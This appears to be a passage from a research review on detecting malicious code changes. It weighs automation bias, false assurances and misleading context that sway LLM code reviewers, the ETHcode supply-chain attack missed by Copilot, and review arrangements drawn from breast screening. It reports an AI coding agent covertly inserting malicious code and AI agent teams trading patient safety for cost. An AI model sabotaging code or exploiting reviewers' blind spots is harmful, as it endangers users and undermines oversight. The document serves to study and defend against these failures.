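Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as more serious than the extra ones GPT-4 had suggested (2.2 versus 1.6 on a three-point scale). The developers using GPT-4's review kept an average of 89% of its points and focused on the lines it had commented on. They also took longer, though this could be due to chance, and felt no more confident.

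GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did unaided, they would have reported

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71

or 71%, instead of 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the developers, who hardly found any planted problems beyond those it listed. The 50% figure does not prove this by itself, because GPT-4 may have found the same easy problems that people find anyway. The smaller number of lines they commented on is better evidence that they searched less widely.

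None of the planted problems was malicious, and most were issues such as duplicated code or wrong documentation. GPT-4's reviews also typically listed about nine problems. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how developers react when an automated review lists no problems, as an attacker would need it to.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on the original results to warn against trusting automated reviews too much. The same paper cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but changes took longer on average to close. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people review code labelled as AI-written, so it addresses trust in an AI author rather than an AI reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review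 in an AI World* (2026) found practitioners divided on whether fully automated review makes code more secure.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 people worked on a programming task with an AI agent that also tried to insert malicious code. According to a newsletter summary, *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 94 of them missed it and 11 caught it. Participants' average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale during the task, and fell to 2.98 after the researchers revealed the sabotage. The 11 who caught it had trusted coding agents less from the start.

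Some participants accepted the malicious code despite a correct security warning on the screen. People can therefore give an automated reviewer too little weight as well as too much. The participants were busy completing a task with the agent, though, so people assigned to review somebody else's change might do better.

### Assurances and alarms

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and some review systems pass their findings to a language model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those findings are wrong. They used pairs of C and C++ functions (self-contained sections of a program), one with a known vulnerability and the other with it repaired. Each function came with notes. Some were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it had.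 Reading the function was enough to disprove either kind of note.

The table shows the results for deepseek-chat, one of the 11 model configurations in the study.

| Function | False note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Assurance | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Repaired | Alarm | 67% | 79% | 80% |

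False assurances lowered the detection rate by 11 percentage points, while false alarms made the model more accurate. The difference may come from how the model handled each kind of claim. In its written answers, it typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the check and dismissing the alarm. After an assurance, it more often repeated the statement as fact and moved on to other code.

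Liu and Gao then measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

Liu and Gao calculated the first difference on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, the result would be zero. They wrote down their prediction before testing seven further models, for which the average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved these models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The detection rate fell significantly in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points.

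One possible explanation is that establishing that a check is missing is harder than finding one that exists. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could recognise most false assurances but often did not check them during a normal review.

This suggested a remedy in which a separate request first checks every note against the code, and the reviewing model then sees which notes the code contradicts. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. A simpler remedy, rewording the assurances as claims to verify, had at first produced a larger gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain fell to 7 points and was no longer significant.

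The size of the effect is uncertain. On the 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by only 6 points compared with true notes, which was not significant. All the models came from four Chinese companies, and the vulnerabilities were accidental. The direction of the effect is still a concern for malicious code, because an attacker would benefit from a false assurance, not a false alarm.

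### Flagging more and judging better

The notes in Liu and Gao's experiment were about particular operations in the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and changed only the background statements about its author, the purpose of the review, or the result of an earlier analysis. All eight changed some of their verdicts.

When an earlier analysis had supposedly marked C and C++ functions "vulnerable" instead of "safe", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, but also 32 points more of the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 instead flagged 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points fewer of the repaired ones.

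A higher detection rate can therefore mean that a model has become better at telling vulnerable changes from safe ones, or only that it flags more of both. Suppose a model flags 60% of vulnerable changes and 40% of safe ones. If those rates rise to 80% and 60%, the model is flagging more changes overall, but the gap between the rates is still 20 points. If it flags 80% of vulnerable changes and still only 40% of safe ones, the gap has grown to 40 points, and the model has become better at telling them apart. A test that contained only vulnerable code would show the same improvement in both cases.

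Shahriar and colleagues found almost entirely the first effect. Across 48 comparisons on C and C++ code, each additional percentage point of detection came with about one additional point of false alarms. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and only about half of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable, whatever background information the models received. The models were therefore hardly better than chance at distinguishing a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

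GPT-5.2 sometimes flagged vulnerable code without identifying the real flaw. When told that a security expert had written the code, it flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed when not told this. It identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and described the wrong flaw in the other five. A developer investigating one of those five warnings might find that the reported problem didn't exist and approve the code.

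Shahriar and colleagues also showed that misleading descriptions can lead automated review to pass vulnerable changes.

### A benchmark in which comments made little difference

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found, more reassuringly, that misleading comments in code did not significantly change how many vulnerabilities commercial or open models detected. He tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability. The five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 92% to 94% with misleading ones. The three open models detected only 53% to 72% without comments.

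The benchmark could not show whether the models judged the code well or just flagged it readily. Every program was vulnerable and Thornton did not measure false alarms, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100% regardless of the comments. He also wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to the models, though a determined attacker might.

The vulnerabilities may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Thornton wrote the programs himself, most were 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary static analysis tools could detect every flaw. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, statements about the author changed detection by about 17 points for flaws that require careful reasoning, but by only about 9 for flaws with an obvious pattern. Misleading text may therefore have little effect when a flaw is obvious and more when it is hard to recognise.

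Thornton's results also suggest that models from different companies share blind spots, so a second model from another company is not a fully independent reviewer. Four of the five commercial models missed the same flaw, in which the time a program takes to respond reveals secret information. The models missed between 4% and 11% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses had been unrelated, there would have been about a 1% chance that at least four models would fail on the same program among the 100 tested.

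### The ETHcode extension

A person and a model can also share a blind spot if both look only at the proposed change. ETHcode is an extension for writing Ethereum blockchain software in the code editor Visual Studio Code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had been installed just over 6,000 times. On 17 June 2025, a user called Airez299 proposed a large change to the extension, which had not been updated since September 2024.

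According to ReversingLabs, which reported the attack, the change had two reviewers: a member of 7finney, the group behind ETHcode, and Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer. Between them they requested minor corrections but found nothing suspicious. The update changed about 4,000 lines, but the attack required only two. One added a dependency with a name similar to that of a dependency ETHcode already used, and the other loaded it. The new dependency contained the malicious code, which downloaded and ran another script on the user's computer.

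A reviewer had to open the new dependency to find the malicious code. That code was obfuscated, which would itself have been suspicious. The Airez299 account had also been created on the day of the proposal, which was another warning sign. ReversingLabs does not report whether the human reviewer saw Copilot's comments first, so the case is not evidence that either deferred to the other.

Visual Studio Code normally updates extensions automatically. By 26 June the extension was gone from Microsoft's marketplace, and 7finney published a clean version on 1 July. ReversingLabs says its scanner had flagged the malicious release before its analysts looked at it closely. The company sells this scanner, so it has an interest in saying so, but the scanner had an advantage over the two reviewers because it examined the finished extension with the dependency's files inside.

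### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Developers can also give a whole project to a team of AI agents that divide the work and review one another's results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a task among eight coding agents. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

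The teams usually made less safe choices than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. They had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was an estimated 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so they statistically explained 84% of it.

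That figure may be too high. The model that read the records had access to each program's performance results, which could have influenced its findings, although its instructions required a quotation to support each one. The analysis also shows only an association, so it cannot prove that the missing checks caused the worse results.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, was more effective. Teams with a safety lead caught more of the cases than ordinary teams, by an estimated 26 percentage points, although the benefit was uneven for two of the five models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points.

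A second task, building a news recommender, gave weaker evidence. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the gap was only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently helped explain it for only one model.

None of the tasks involved malware review. The agents knew about the conflict between safety and cost, and nobody was trying to hide anything from them. A team of agents that divided up a large code change might similarly check each part and never test the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues did not examine whether a safety lead would help such a team find malicious code.

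## Review arrangements that raise detection

A project can combine several changes to its review process, since no single change deals with all of deference, divided responsibility and shared blind spots. Much of the best evidence for combining changes comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers often examine the same X-ray and doctors later learn which cancers the readers missed.

### From separate verdicts to one decision

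A project that can afford two reviewers for each change, app or model could use this procedure:

1. Each reviewer examines the item and records a verdict, with reasons, without seeing the other's.
2. When both have finished, the review software reveals the verdicts. The originals stay on record even if somebody has second thoughts.
3. If the verdicts differ, the reviewer who objected points to the evidence, and the other tries to explain it or suggests a test that would settle the matter.
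4. One named person other than the author makes the decision and writes down why.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts with reasons | Deferring to an earlier approval, or leaving the reading to somebody else | A second full reading of every item |
| Revealing the verdicts together | Changing a verdict to match a colleague's | Waiting for the slower reviewer |
| Examining disagreements | Ignoring or outvoting a correct objection | A discussion each time, usually about a false alarm |
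| One named person decides | Everybody expecting somebody else to act | Dependence on that person's honesty and judgement |

Both reviewers need the exact files that users will receive, or a reproducible build that lets them confirm those files were built from the source. Two people reviewing the code in xz's public repository would have missed the altered script however long they discussed it, because the script was only in the release archive.

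The illustrative reviewers from the beginning, who each flag 60% of malicious items and 10% of harmless ones, show what the procedure could achieve. If their errors are unrelated, both flag 36% of the malicious items, they disagree about 48%, and both pass 16%. For harmless items the shares are 1%, 18% and 81%. Suppose the project blocks whatever both flag, and the person who decides upholds 80% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones. Then

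detection rate = 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.744

false alarm rate = 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.028

The group does better than one reviewer on both measures. If any objection blocked an item, the group would catch 84% of malicious items but also stop 19% of harmless ones.

The result depends heavily on the last step, when someone decides whether to uphold an objection. If one item in 400 is malicious, only about one disagreement in 150 concerns a real threat, so the person deciding will mostly hear mistaken objections. If that person grew tired of them and upheld only 30% of the correct ones, detection would fall to 50%, which is worse than with a single reviewer whose objection is final. The procedure also doesn't catch the 16% of malicious items that both reviewers pass, because nobody discusses those.

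### Two readers for every mammogram

In many European screening programmes, two trained readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. The number of cancers that appear before the next screening gives an estimate of how many the readers missed. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that the readers find, so these readers also look for rare targets, unlike the analysts in the DARPA tests.

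Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands in which neither reader knew the other's verdict. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. Recalls rose from 2,928 to 3,540, and 530 of the 612 additional recalls were false alarms. The second readers therefore added 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers.

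The women had 866 known cancers, including those that appeared later. The first readers caught 71%, and the first and second readers together caught 81%. If the second readers had been equally good and their misses had been unrelated to the first readers', the pair would have caught 92%. The misses were evidently related, even though the readers gave separate verdicts. But some of the later cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray or not yet present, which would explain part of the gap. Coolen and colleagues also point out that the first readers might have read differently if nobody had been checking after them.

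#### Hiding the first verdict

Dutch researchers also compared hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader with showing it. The programme switched between the two arrangements every month and recalled any woman whom either reader flagged. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), the readers detected 83% of cancers when the first verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Hiding it also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3% and the share of women with a false alarm from 2.2% to 2.6%.

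Data from Cooper and colleagues on 1,119,191 women in England show no such gain in detection. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided. Screening detected about 82% of cancers whether or not the second reader could see the first reader's verdict. The recall rate was slightly lower when the verdict was hidden, at 3.96% instead of 4.16%.

In the English data, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the first verdict was hidden and 33% if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing that verdict made almost no difference. Second readers apparently deferred to decisions to recall but not to decisions to clear. The equivalent of clearing a woman in code review is approving the code, and deferring to approvals would let malicious code through.

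In the Dutch study, by contrast, detection fell when second readers could see that a colleague had cleared a woman. The English study is much larger, but most of its centres used only one of the two arrangements. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their verdicts, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways. The Dutch comparison is fairer because the arrangement switched every month, although it comes from one region.

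Seniority seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screenings in which the second reader could choose whether to look at the first reader's verdict. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with colleagues who had less. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but many pairs had read too few mammograms for a reliable comparison. The records also do not show which second readers had looked at the first verdict.

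De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing an experienced colleague's opinion first. They would learn much the same thing if both readers recorded their verdicts before seeing each other's, and this would keep the readings independent.

#### Settling disagreements

In a follow-up to the Dutch comparison, a third radiologist reviewed the cases on which the first two had disagreed and decided whether to recall each woman. Cooper and colleagues report the figures in this table.

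| First verdict | Who can recall a woman | Women recalled | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Either reader | 2.9% | 76% |
| Visible | Third reader, if the two disagree | 2.3% | 73% |
| Hidden | Either reader | 3.3% | 83% |
| Hidden | Third reader, if the two disagree | 2.2% | 76% |

With the first verdict hidden, the third reader would have avoided a third of the recalls but lost the entire gain in detection. The third reader decided after the fact, with no patient waiting, so decisions in practice could differ.

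Results from England are more encouraging. Diagnostic Imaging reports an analysis of 805,206 women, of whom first readers recalled 4.76%. The rate fell to 4.08% after a third reader or a group settled disagreements, even though only the second reader had found 627 of the 7,055 cancers. As in the worked example, adding a second reader and a good way of settling disagreements increased detection and reduced recalls compared with one reader.

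Most disagreements still turn out to be false alarms. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of meetings at one breast screening unit. Staff discussed 815 women about whom the readers had disagreed, recalled 312 and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disagreements. If threats to a software project are rarer than that, its reviewers would probably find fewer per disagreement.

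#### How far the parallel goes

Code reviewers have a harder job than mammogram readers in several ways. Unlike a tumour, an attacker can study the reviewers to learn how to evade them. Mammograms are also much more alike than programs, and readers in England must examine at least 5,000 a year, so they get far more practice at one task than code reviewers do. Screening programmes usually learn about missed cancers within a few years, whereas a missed backdoor may never be discovered.

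A second reading is also cheap in breast screening. Coolen and colleagues note that a screening in the Netherlands cost €66 in 2014, less than a tenth of which paid for the radiologists. By contrast, a second reading of a large code change can take an expert several hours.

### Predicting what an app should do

Reviewers can defer to an author's explanation as well as to a colleague's verdict. Ernst and colleagues, whose checker outperformed the control team in the DARPA tests, designed an app store audit that makes this less likely. The developer submits the source code, labels that show where sensitive data comes from and where it may go, and a short policy that lists every permitted movement of data. A voice recorder's policy might allow sound to go from the microphone to a file, but it would be suspicious if it also allowed sound to go to the internet.

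The auditor first reads only the app's description and lists the data flows the app should need, then compares this list with the developer's policy. If they differ, the developer has to change the policy or the description. An auditor who read the policy first might find a good reason for every data flow in it.

Next, the checker verifies that the code moves data only in the ways the agreed policy allows. It cannot settle every case automatically, so the auditor reads the developer's justification for each overridden warning. The auditor also examines places where sensitive data determines what the program does next, because such branches can leak a secret without copying it. For example, a program could count through every possible card number and send the number that matches the user's.

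In a trial, two graduate students who had never used the checker audited 11 apps totaling 9,437 lines of code. They took 269 minutes, about 24 per app, and spent 35% of that time on the policies. They looked at 27 overridden warnings and at 213 of the 789 places where the programs branched. They accepted the ten harmless apps, one after its developer corrected a justification, and took five minutes to reject the only malicious one, a photo-sharing app of 141 lines.

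The trial included only one malicious app, so it provides little evidence about the detection rate. The 269 minutes also exclude the developer's share of the work. Members of the research team needed 26 hours to label the 11 apps, mostly because they first had to understand code they had not written. The original developers would presumably have been faster.

Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could persuade the auditor to approve malware by writing a misleading explanation. The trial suggests that this is a serious weakness. The auditors found many unexpected data flows that turned out to be necessary, and they wanted clearer rules about what to accept. An auditor who is used to approving such flows may also approve a malicious one.

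### Known threats in the queue

People who seldom see a threat may stop expecting one. Airports try to prevent this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the machine reveals the test and removes the picture so the screener can check the bag again. The airport learns what share of test images each screener finds, and screeners see threats much more often than they otherwise would.

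In laboratory experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets that came afterwards. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it can also raise the false alarm rate. The benefit is hard to confirm at airports, because screeners encounter too few real bombs for anyone to measure an improvement.

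Repetitive work does not always make people less accurate. NIHR Evidence describes a randomised trial in which mammogram readers recalled fewer women as they worked through about 40 cases, with no loss of detection. Code reviewers might also stay accurate, and planting threats in the code they review would be one way to test this.

A software project could test its reviewers by having an organiser slip known threats into the review queue. The University of Minnesota's flawed Linux patches were in effect such a test, but the maintainers had not agreed to it and the safeguard was an emailed warning. A project would do better to get its reviewers' consent in advance without telling them the dates, and to make test items technically impossible to release, even if everybody approves them. The organiser should also include harmless items that look similar, so that the test measures false alarms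 as well as detection.

If one real item in 400 is malicious and the organiser adds one planted threat for every 50 real items, reviewers will see a threat about once in 45 items, with 2% more work. Measuring one person's detection rate takes longer. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted threats has a measured rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%.

Software testers have also used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 60% of the planted threats and three real ones, the estimate is

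3 / 0.6 = 5

real threats, two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that the real threats are no harder to find than the planted ones. An attacker's may well be harder, particularly if the organiser and the reviewers share a blind spot.

The code-review experiments described earlier planted flaws once, to see what people would find. They did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert.

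### Where to spend expert time

Experts cannot read everything, so it matters which items they see. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues studied this in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Malware and detection tools have changed a lot since then, so the study's percentages are mainly of historical interest.

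The researchers trained a statistical model to recognise malware, retrained it every week, and tested it on the following week's files. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it detected 72% of the malware. An average of ten expert reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. The first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, the next 70 added less than a fifth of a point each on average, and reviews beyond 80 a day added little.

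The experts' verdicts served as training examples, so one review could help the model recognise many later files. The system left out files that antivirus engines had already flagged or that the model classified as clearly malicious. It sent experts the most suspicious of the remaining files and treated the rest as harmless. A review could therefore change the training data only by finding malware that the engines and the model had missed. The usual method, which sends experts the files a model is least certain about, had a detection rate 17 percentage points lower with the same number of reviews and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

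Miller and colleagues simulated the experts by revealing the verdicts that antivirus engines reached at least eight months after data collection ended. The 89% detection rate therefore assumes 80 correct answers a day. When the simulated experts missed 10% of the malicious files and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, detection fell to 82%. Those errors were random. If real experts all overlooked the same kind of malware, they would teach the model that it was harmless, which could do more damage.

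The study also shows that a test can easily overstate a tool's detection rate. Without any expert help, the model appeared to detect 91% of malware when the researchers trained it on verdicts that became available only months later, compared with 72% when they used only the engines' verdicts available at the time.

Tools can also direct an expert's attention within a single app. *Security Toolbox for Detecting Novel and Sophisticated Android Malware* (Holland, Deering and colleagues, 2015) describes how another DARPA team used a program that listed suspicious features and drew diagrams of how data moved through the code. The analyst used the list and diagrams to form a theory about what the app might be doing, then queried the program to test it. The team audited 77 apps, 62 of which contained malware designed to evade automatic detection. It classified 66 correctly, missed the malware in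 five, and found harmful behaviour that nobody had intended in the other six.

Calling every app malicious would have been right for 62 of the 77, so getting 66 right is only a modest improvement. The team detected between 82% and 92% of the planted malware, depending on how many of the last six apps also contained it. Holland and colleagues report that their team consistently beat a control team that used standard tools, but do not give the control team's scores.

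### Splitting large changes

Reviewers often complain about changes that mix several purposes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2018) tested whether splitting such changes helps. Fourteen software developers and students reviewed one change of about 100 lines to a small computer game. The change added a new behaviour for an enemy character and reorganised existing code. Another 14 reviewed the same lines as two separate changes. The researchers had planted three ordinary bugs.

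| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, of 42 possible | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average reviewing time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it might not have been if the researchers had adjusted for the number of comparisons. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection in either direction. Splitting a change of thousands of lines might also help more than splitting one that was already short.

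Fewer false alarms would leave reviewers more time for real problems. But splitting large changes could also help an attacker who spreads malicious code over several changes. A project that splits large changes should therefore have somebody read the parts together, ideally the person who makes the final decision.

### Requiring two people to approve

Many projects do not let anyone publish a change alone. On GitHub, for example, a project can require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change, and authors cannot approve their own changes. If an attacker steals one maintainer's password and proposes a malicious change under that name, someone else still has to approve it.

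If a project requires only one approval, a thief who has stolen a maintainer's account can propose a change from a new account and approve it with the stolen one. Requiring approvals from two maintainers prevents this. The project also has to cancel earlier approvals when the author adds new code, and it must not exempt administrators from the rule. The same rule should cover release archives and the accounts that publish them, or a thief can skip code review.

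A rule that two accounts must approve each change doesn't guarantee that two people have read it. Someone with a stolen maintainer account always succeeds without the rule, but with it must also get past one honest maintainer. If that maintainer reads carefully and catches 60% of malicious changes, 40% of attempts succeed. If the maintainer approves almost anything a colleague has already approved and catches only 5%, 95% succeed. The ETHcode update had two reviewers, one of them an AI model, and neither noticed the malicious dependency.

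One attacker can also control both accounts, as may have happened at xz when Jia Tan merged Hans Jansen's code. A second approval is worth more if the project knows that the two maintainers are different people, and even more if they reach their verdicts independently.

The rule takes a second person's time for every change, including trivial ones. It also delays urgent fixes when few maintainers are available, and a project with one active maintainer cannot follow it.

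### Ranking the measures

The table ranks these measures by how strong the evidence is that they help people detect more of what they are looking for. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement, because it requires weighing large studies of other subjects against small studies of the relevant one.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested on malicious code in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independent reader | Large field studies of mammography | No |
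| Analysis tools that direct an expert within an app | Two DARPA teams that did better than control teams | Yes, by the tools' own developers |
| Hiding the first verdict | Higher detection in the Netherlands, no clear change in England | No |
| Sending the most suspicious files to experts | 1.1 million real files | Yes, but with simulated experts |
| Planted threats | Laboratory searches for rare targets | No |
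| Predicting an app's behaviour before reading the developer's policy | Audit of 11 apps | One malicious app |
| Approval by two people | The rule's logic, which covers stolen accounts but not careless reading | No |
| Splitting large changes | 28 people, with no gain in detection | No |

Having a named person settle disagreements does not belong in this ranking, because it mainly reduces false alarms and can lower detection. A short security instruction would rank near the top because, in a randomised experiment, it tripled the share of reviewers who found an ordinary vulnerability. However, that experiment did not include malicious code either.

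A measure can rank low in the table just because nobody has run a suitable test of it. Hiding the first verdict would be one of the easiest measures to test on code, because a project could switch it on and off every month, as the Dutch screening programme did, and count how many planted threats reviewers miss.
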